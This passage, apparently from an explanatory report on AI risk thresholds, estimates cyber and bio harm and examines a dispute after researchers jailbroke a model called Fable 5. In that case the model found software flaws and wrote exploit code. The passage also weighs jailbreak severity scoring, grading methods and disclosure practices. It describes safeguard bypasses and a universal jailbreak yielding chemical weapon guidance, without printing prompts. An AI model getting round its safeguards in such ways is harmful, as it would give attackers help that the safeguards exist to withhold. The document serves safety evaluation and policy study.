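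Using the 60% is also a judgment, because the simulated network had no defenders. They also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, which gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the rate they used. They did not resolve the discrepancy.

### Annual totals and single incidents

The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to the damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with the total damage for a year. A thousand frauds costing $1 million each would reach their limit, even though no single fraud would come close to the limit in SB 53. They acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. About 73% of their total comes from high-volume attacks, such as phishing and business email fraud, by less sophisticated criminals. Each successful attack of this kind causes between $10,000 and $550,000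 in harm.

Their inputs also give a rough estimate of how much public access raises the yearly chance of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in harm. Only two of the ten pathways average that much harm per incident: attacks on critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and national-scale compromises, at $10 billion. Public access adds 1.2 attempted infrastructure attacks a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 attempted national-scale compromises, each with a 0.1% chance. The combined added chance is about 0.26% a year, or one in 380.

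Under the same assumptions, the model is 68 times over the annual limit but has only a 0.26% chance of leading to the kind of incident the law describes. That estimate is probably too low, because some attacks on the other pathways would do far more damage than average. Even a 0.26% chance may not be acceptable for a billion-dollar harm. But anyone judging whether a release creates a catastrophic risk should use this probability, not a total made up mostly of ordinary fraud.

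### One completed attack

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold based on test results rather than dollars. A model would cross it if it completed AISI's simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and its developer would then have to strengthen safeguards. The evaluators would fix the test setup and the number of runs in advance, and each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

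A completion rate is "distinguishable from zero" if the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. With the chosen interval, Clopper–Pearson, a single completion is enough to meet this requirement, because a model that truly could not complete the attack would never do so. The requirement therefore doesn't serve its purpose of preventing one lucky run from deciding the result. With one completion in ten runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.25%.

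The number of runs therefore strongly affects the result. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of completing at least one of ten runs, and a 79% chance of completing at least one of 30. Evaluators could instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%, which would take at least three completions in ten runs. By Anterola and colleagues' count, GPT-5.5 made two completions and would fall below that threshold, while Mythos Preview made six and would cross it.

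The proposal is close to the possibility standard, since it depends only on whether the model can carry out the attack, regardless of how many people would try it or how well their targets are defended. But it is narrower in that evaluators must see the model complete the attack, so a developer that merely could not rule out that the model can do so would have no finding.

Anterola and colleagues argue that the threshold would be justified even if their dollar figures were wrong. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so they see the first completion as a real change in what models can do, and the harm model helps explain why that change matters. They also think people would find it harder to dispute a line between zero and anything above it than a line at, say, 5%, which someone would have to defend.

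The dollar figures would support a much stricter threshold. Under the same assumptions, a publicly accessible model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in damage by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. Anyone who accepted both the estimate and the $1 billion limit would have to restrict models well below the proposed threshold. The argument for the threshold therefore has to rest on the importance of autonomous intrusion, and a supporter of the likelihood standard could reasonably ask for more evidence than one success in an undefended network.

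The lowest threshold will also do little to distinguish the newest models from one another, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved a harder simulation. Anterola and colleagues propose further levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets autonomously. They intend all the levels to guide capability thresholds, and leave the decision to release a model to a fuller assessment of its safeguards.

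### Why biology has no comparable figure

Anterola and colleagues can write the same equation for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but they judge the evidence too weak to set a numerical threshold because researchers have no good data for any of its three terms. The number of sophisticated biological attacks attempted in modern times is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from beginning to end, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

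Tests don't fill the gap, because they cover the stages unevenly. Models now do very well on questions about planning, but no widely accepted test measures how much AI helps with preparing an agent for use or releasing it. Those later stages may keep the overall chance of success low, as Olvera argued, but better laboratory automation could make them easier. An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a stage, in which case a formula that allows for only one would underestimate the likelihood of an attack.

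The researchers describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate a range for the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The developer would have to act if, for instance, the 90th-percentile estimate was at least a doubling of an attacker's overall chance of success. The uplift would have to come mainly from the stages that now hold attackers back, so another high score on a knowledge test would not be enough. Nobody has yet published the estimates this rule needs.

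### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasters can skip the stages and estimate the outcome directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top-performing team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

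An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the forecast is roughly right, it would justify considerable spending on safeguards, because the required probability falls as the harm grows. Part of the forecast's condition may also already be met, since the best models now score far above individual experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

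But the 1.2 points can't all be attributed to one developer's release. The forecast assumes that language models in general have these abilities, and if several companies offer them, withholding one model prevents only part of the added risk. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of language models. If they can match expert virologists, specialized biological software and laboratory robots may be better too, and some forecasters probably took that into account.

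The study also asked participants to forecast the risk under various safeguards, which makes it more relevant to a developer's decision than a forecast of danger alone. Safeguards could prevent at most 80% of the total risk, because removing the entire increase would still leave the 0.3% baseline.

### How the estimates can go wrong

The conclusion that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion a year holds even if some inputs are far off. At the central baseline, Anterola and colleagues' assumed increases in attempts would have to be 68 times too high to overturn it. Public access would then raise phishing by about 0.3% instead of 20%.

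The conclusion is much less secure once defenders are included, because the headline figure is based on the assumption that AI doesn't help them. When Anterola and colleagues assume that defensive AI cancels some of the added harm from simple attacks, the total stays far above $1 billion. But defenders can also use AI against the $500 billion of crime that would happen anyway, and reducing that by 14% would cancel the entire $67.9 billion.

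The calculation could also underestimate the harm, because it counts only extra attempts and existing criminals could use the model too. If everyone attacking large companies with ransomware succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the added harm on that pathway would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion.

The result for vetted access is more fragile. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetted access reduces exposure to skilled criminal groups to 0.9% of the public level. If the true figure were 5%, because some groups used stolen accounts or front companies, the added harm would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion and exceed the limit.

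Multiplying estimates also increases the uncertainty. If six inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of two, independently and in either direction, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few rare attacks do most of the damage, because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average rather than the full variety of outcomes. They would model such extreme cases separately.

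Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack underestimates the chance of completing it when attackers who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose an attack has four steps and half of all attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker has a 90% chance at each step, and an unskilled one has a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying 50% four times gives about 6%. But about 33% of attackers would complete all four steps, because those who get past the first are mostly skilled and will probably get past the rest. Multiplying gives the right answer if experts estimate each step only for attackers who have completed the previous ones. Murray and colleagues ask experts to do this, but it is easy to forget when answering dozens of questions.

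If a model makes attacks succeed more often, more people will try them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this. Anterola and colleagues estimate extra attempts as a percentage of existing ones, but that estimate may be far too low if one person can run thousands of automated attacks. Their exposure scalars, by contrast, may overstate how well safeguards work, because they count harm as prevented even when the attacker switches to an open-weight model.

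Biosecurity experts have never seen the event they are forecasting, so they get little of the feedback that weather forecasters get the next day. Even a decade without such an epidemic would teach them little, because the chance of that is about 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely would end the decade favoring the lower one by only 53% to 47%.

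Experts can get faster feedback by predicting intermediate results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without language models. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. This is a good reason to include skilled forecasters on such panels, although people who predict trials well may not predict attacks well. After participants learned the result and saw one another's forecasts, most slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who see the same information and each other's answers can converge on a mistake.

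### Guesses that other people can correct

Murray and colleagues defend their method mainly by arguing that a stated guess can be corrected. If a company says only that its model doesn't "significantly" increase risk or provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance", a critic can't tell whether it expects few attackers, strong safeguards or little damage. If it publishes a number for each, the critic can say which one is wrong and recalculate. For example, a reader who prefers AISI's earlier result for Mythos Preview, three completions in ten, can replace the 60% in Anterola and colleagues' model with 30%. This lowers the estimated added harm under public access from $67.9 billion to $58.9 billion.

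A numerical prediction can also be checked against later events. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and nothing happens, its makers have to reconsider. But Anterola and colleagues predict an increase of only about 14%, and researchers know the total only to within a factor of ten. Surveys that used the same method every year might detect such a change, but separating AI's contribution from everything else that affects cybercrime would be hard. For now, researchers are more likely to correct the individual inputs than the total.

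People may quote the total without its qualifications, and a company that already wants to release a model could use a low estimate to make the decision look rigorous. These are good reasons to publish the ranges and the sources of the inputs, and to have someone outside the company check them. They are weaker reasons to avoid estimating because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one.

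An explicit estimate also shows which measurement would be most useful. In the cyber model, the result for vetted access could reverse depending on whether it lets in 0.9% or 5% of the misuse by skilled criminal groups. Learning whether global cybercrime costs $500 billion or $1 trillion would not change the result for any release condition. A developer could start to measure how much misuse vetted access lets in by having testers apply under false identities and try to take over approved accounts, then publishing how often they got in.

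## How do red teams decide that a jailbreak is a safety finding?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model without a license. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone for almost three weeks, while arguing that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Red teams face the same kind of disagreement whenever they get past a safeguard, because a bypass shows that one barrier can fail but doesn't test most of the steps from capability to harm.

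### The dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past Fable 5's safeguards within days. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on June 11. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic shortly after 5 p.m. the next day. It covered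 both models and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models that evening.

The two sides give conflicting accounts of the hours before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and knowing wouldn't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

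Anthropic judged the danger itself by the marginal-uplift standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The statement did not mention the exploit code, but Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She read it and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

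Anthropic also pointed out that its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A user who gets past the filters may therefore have unblocked only routine work, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Before the release, government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

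Sacks was more concerned about the capability behind the safeguards. He argued that the jailbreak got past the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that this was hard to call anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the flaws Amazon reported are a small sample of what the technique could produce.

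Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a model that finds easy flaws in one program might find difficult ones in another. Testers could check by trying the same technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it has not described such a test. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published its evidence.

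Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. When a member of Congress pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right about their view, it is hard to see how CAISI's work could have supported the order, unless officials thought even very strong safeguards were inadequate for this model.

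Officials had other worries. According to the White House account in Axios, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted, so the order is weak evidence of how severe they thought the jailbreak was.

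The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 but reserved the right to reimpose them, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the user. But Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier probably does little to keep Amazon's results from anyone. It is useful mainly if the technique could have gotten something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 can't produce.

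### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that have access to Mythos. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes.

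| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with existing tools | Output at an expert's level, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences | What becomes possible |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | What becomes possible |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Likelihood of use |
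| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public | Likelihood of use |

The first axis is stricter than the possibility standard because it counts only what attackers could not already do. Breadth also has some bearing on likelihood, since an attack with several steps is more likely to succeed if the same jailbreak helps with all of them. But none of the axes measures how many people want to carry out an attack or how well their targets are defended.

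Testers add the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the result is CJS-0. They can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or becomes worse in combination with another jailbreak.

Adding the scores may seem wrong, since expected harm is a product. But Anthropic calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying:

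log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d.

If each point represented a threefold increase in harm, a jailbreak with six points would be 729 (3⁶) times as serious as one with none. Capability gain has its own rule because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can do has an expected harm of zero, however easy it is to find. A zero for discoverability should not cancel the other scores, because a secret jailbreak might still leak.

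Adding the scores works only if a point matters about equally on every axis, and Anthropic gives no evidence that it does. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 3 for breadth and 0 on the other two axes, while another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6 and get the same provisional level, even though the first is a powerful technique that almost nobody could find or use and the second is a weak one within many people's reach. A developer would want to keep the first confidential until it had a fix, but secrecy would help much less with the second.

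Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, it would have greatly increased what attackers could do. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw today, the jailbreak rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4.

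Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score about zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. An official who believed that it opened up the full abilities of Mythos could give it the maximum of 4. The scale would not have ended this disagreement, but it would have focused both sides on what a jailbroken Fable 5 can do that other available models can't, which testers can determine.

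In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft. No later version seems to have come out, and no other developer appears to have formally adopted the scale.

### What software security keeps separate

The CJS scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 or more are critical. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* quotes the organization behind CVSS, which describes the score as a measure of severity. Security teams use two other sources to find out whether anyone is likely to exploit a flaw and whether anyone already has.

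| System | Question | Answer | Closest standard for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is the flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 | Possibility |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | How likely is someone to exploit it in the next 30 days? | A probability | Likelihood |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog | Has someone already exploited it? | A list of confirmed cases | Observed-misuse |

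Severity, likelihood of exploitation, and known exploitation can suggest different priorities. Suppose flaw A has a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, while flaw B has a severity of 6.5 and a 40% chance. A team that can fix only one this week should probably choose B. If the KEV catalog lists a third flaw in software the team uses, the team should usually fix that one first, because attackers are already exploiting it.

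*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that organizations were wrong to use severity scores alone to decide what to fix. It reports that using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work, and that the US cybersecurity agency has replaced its CVSS-based rules for federal agencies with a procedure that includes more context. It predicts that a jailbreak score will need similar additions. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, but the CJS scale has no axis for this difference.

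The CJS scale also combines severity and likelihood in a single level, so someone who sees only "CJS-2" can't tell which is high. Developers could largely solve this by publishing the four scores along with the level.

A closer copy of EPSS for jailbreaks would have very little data to use. EPSS relies on records of past attacks on known software flaws, which many security companies collect. Most evidence about jailbreaks is in the private logs of the companies that run the models, and there are no such logs for open-weight models.

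A KEV catalog for jailbreaks would also need a different definition of exploitation. Someone who exploits a software flaw has usually broken into something, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may only want a funny screenshot, so the catalog should list cases where people wanted the answers for an attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

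Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than software flaws. A patch can remove a software flaw completely, but users can often get around a block by rewording the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show that the remaining prompts are easy to find or that the answers are useful, so a developer may still be able to stop nearly everyone who tries.

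Developers also have less incentive to fix jailbreaks than most organizations do to patch their own systems, because fixing a jailbreak mostly protects strangers rather than the developer. The fix may also cause more refusals for the developer's own customers.

### Answers that don't help

Red teams often report a success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when testers use a particular jailbreak. This can be badly misleading, because an answer may be vague or wrong. Suppose testers try two jailbreaks on the same 100 requests:

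| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model answers | 90 | 20 |
| Answers that would help an attacker | 5 | 15 |

By success rate, A is more than four times as serious as B. By useful answers, B is three times as serious as A.

Graders measure usefulness by giving refusals no credit and checking whether other answers are correct, specific and complete enough to act on. This is easiest in cybersecurity, where they can run the code and see whether it works. In biology, they usually need experts to judge a written answer.

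Red teams should also consider how much work the user still has to do. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws in a program and only three are real, the jailbreak scores lower for capability gain on the CJS scale because the attacker still has to pick out the three.

Experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model as the grader. A grader that is too lenient, like the one Jin and colleagues used, can reverse a ranking. If it accepts every useful answer but also one in five useless ones, it will count 22 answers as useful for A (5 correctly and 17 wrongly) and 16 for B (15 correctly and 1 wrongly). Testers would be able to detect the problem and correct the totals by having experts check a random sample.

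A low success rate can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, even a filter that blocks a technique 99% of the time has a 63% chance of letting it through at least once in 100 attempts. However, a developer may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Anthropic also says that when Amazon's technique gets past the new classifier, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Red teams should therefore report how many attempts a useful answer takes and whether the developer would have noticed them.

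### From effort to risk

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped develop a method for estimating real-world risk from the effort a jailbreak takes. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as part of an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way.

Red-teamers try to misuse the model and estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. Testing everything together is often impractical, so they can test the components separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the results into an "uplift model", which also uses capability tests and threat models to estimate how far the safeguards would discourage real misuse and how much risk remains.

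Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with a certain kind of attack. Sixty of them would give up after a day of failing to get it, 30 after a week and 10 after a month. Anyone who gets the help becomes two percentage points more likely to succeed in the attack.

| Effort needed to get past the safeguards | People who persist | Added successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100 | 2 |
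| Two days | 40 | 0.8 |
| Two weeks | 10 | 0.2 |
| Two months | 0 | 0 |

If the red team needs two weeks, the safeguards prevent 90% of the added attacks. If someone then finds a jailbreak that reduces the effort to two days, the rate rises by 0.6 attacks per year. A developer that fixes the jailbreak within 30 days limits the increase to about 0.05 attacks.

A developer can use this calculation to set a deadline. Suppose it accepts no more than 0.5 added attacks in a year and already expects 0.2. That leaves room for another 0.3, which the two-day jailbreak would add in six months. If the jailbreak became public and took almost no effort, it would add attacks at a rate of 1.8 a year, and the developer would have only two months to respond. Under this method, a jailbreak is a safety finding if it would push the risk past a limit set in advance.

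The weakest inputs are the number of attackers and how long they persist, which nobody can observe directly. Red-teamers' effort is also an imperfect guide to the effort attackers would need. An expert may find in two days what would take a novice months, so the estimate could exaggerate the danger from novices. But once an expert publishes a technique, a novice may be able to copy it in minutes. Adding up the times from separate tests can also overstate the effort needed. If users need a day to get past the trained refusals and a week to get past the filters, the total is eight days only if no single technique defeats both.

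AISI expects new techniques to appear and more people to look for them after a model's release, so it recommends continuing to measure the risk, for example by testing more or paying people to report jailbreaks. If the estimate becomes unacceptable, the developer should improve the safeguards or change how it offers the model. AISI describes the method as one option among several. It is more informative than the CJS scale because a developer can compare its estimate with a limit, but it needs far more information. The CJS scale is probably more practical in the first hours after a report, and a developer could save the fuller calculation for jailbreaks that score above zero.

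### Report everything, or rank first?

The main argument for reporting every bypass to the developer is that a single finding reveals little about what a jailbreak can do. The person who finds one may have tried only easy requests, as Amazon's researchers perhaps did. Two bypasses that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and only someone who has received both can notice. A technique may also work on several companies' models, or give access to much more in the next model.

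Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks. The main arguments for ranking reports are that investigating them takes time and that each new filter may block more legitimate work. Suppose a team receives 1,000 reports, ten of them serious, and can investigate five a day. If it takes them in random order, a serious report will wait about 100 working days on average. If a quick first look puts the ten serious reports at the front, the team will finish them in two days. But a serious report that the first look misses could wait most of a year.

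These positions conflict only if every report requires the same response. Requiring people to report a bypass is a small burden, and the developer can then decide how to respond based on the likely harm. But Anthropic said in its June statement that withdrawing a model over any bypass would, as a standard, essentially halt new releases across the industry, which is plausible if no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

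Developers usually rank jailbreaks themselves, which gives them a lot of power. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria and have reasons to give low grades. A serious jailbreak damages a company's reputation for safety, and a written record of it could help someone who later sues for negligence. These incentives don't show that any particular grade is wrong, and some grades can be partly checked. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, Anthropic named the models it used for comparison, so outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat at least part of the test.

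Under the CJS scale, the developer can't set the final level below the calculated one. But a developer that wants a low rating can still get it by scoring the capability gain as zero at the start. An outside check should therefore focus on that score, including which other models the developer compared against and whether it tried the jailbreak on difficult targets.

Many jailbreaks never reach this stage. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws or have no such program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

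OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement prohibits them from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. A researcher bound by those terms could not have reported a jailbreak to the Treasury the way Amazon did. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no such agreement and lets them publish once they have coordinated the timing.

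Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks that help with weapons. Publishing a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen could help an attacker if the developer hasn't fixed the problem yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should protect full prompts and harmful outputs, but they object to keeping the rest secret indefinitely, and they want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the public can learn that a serious jailbreak existed and how long it took to fix without learning how to use it.

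A government would not automatically make the decision more fairly. In June, Commerce acted without the review by other departments that an export license normally involves, and its letter did not explain the danger in detail. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. A government is more likely to have the classified information needed to judge some threats, but it should have to state which standard it is using and let the developer respond to the evidence.

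Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and allow a limited time for fixes before disclosure. Software security has had a similar organization, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, which gives him an interest in the subject but also relevant experience. He reports that developers dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and decide for themselves when to fix a problem.

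The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing industry body to maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. Either arrangement would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a jailbreak by its own criteria. A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, so it would need strong security and should delete details it no longer needs. If it published how often people report jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long fixes take, researchers would have some of the records they need to predict which jailbreaks attackers will use.
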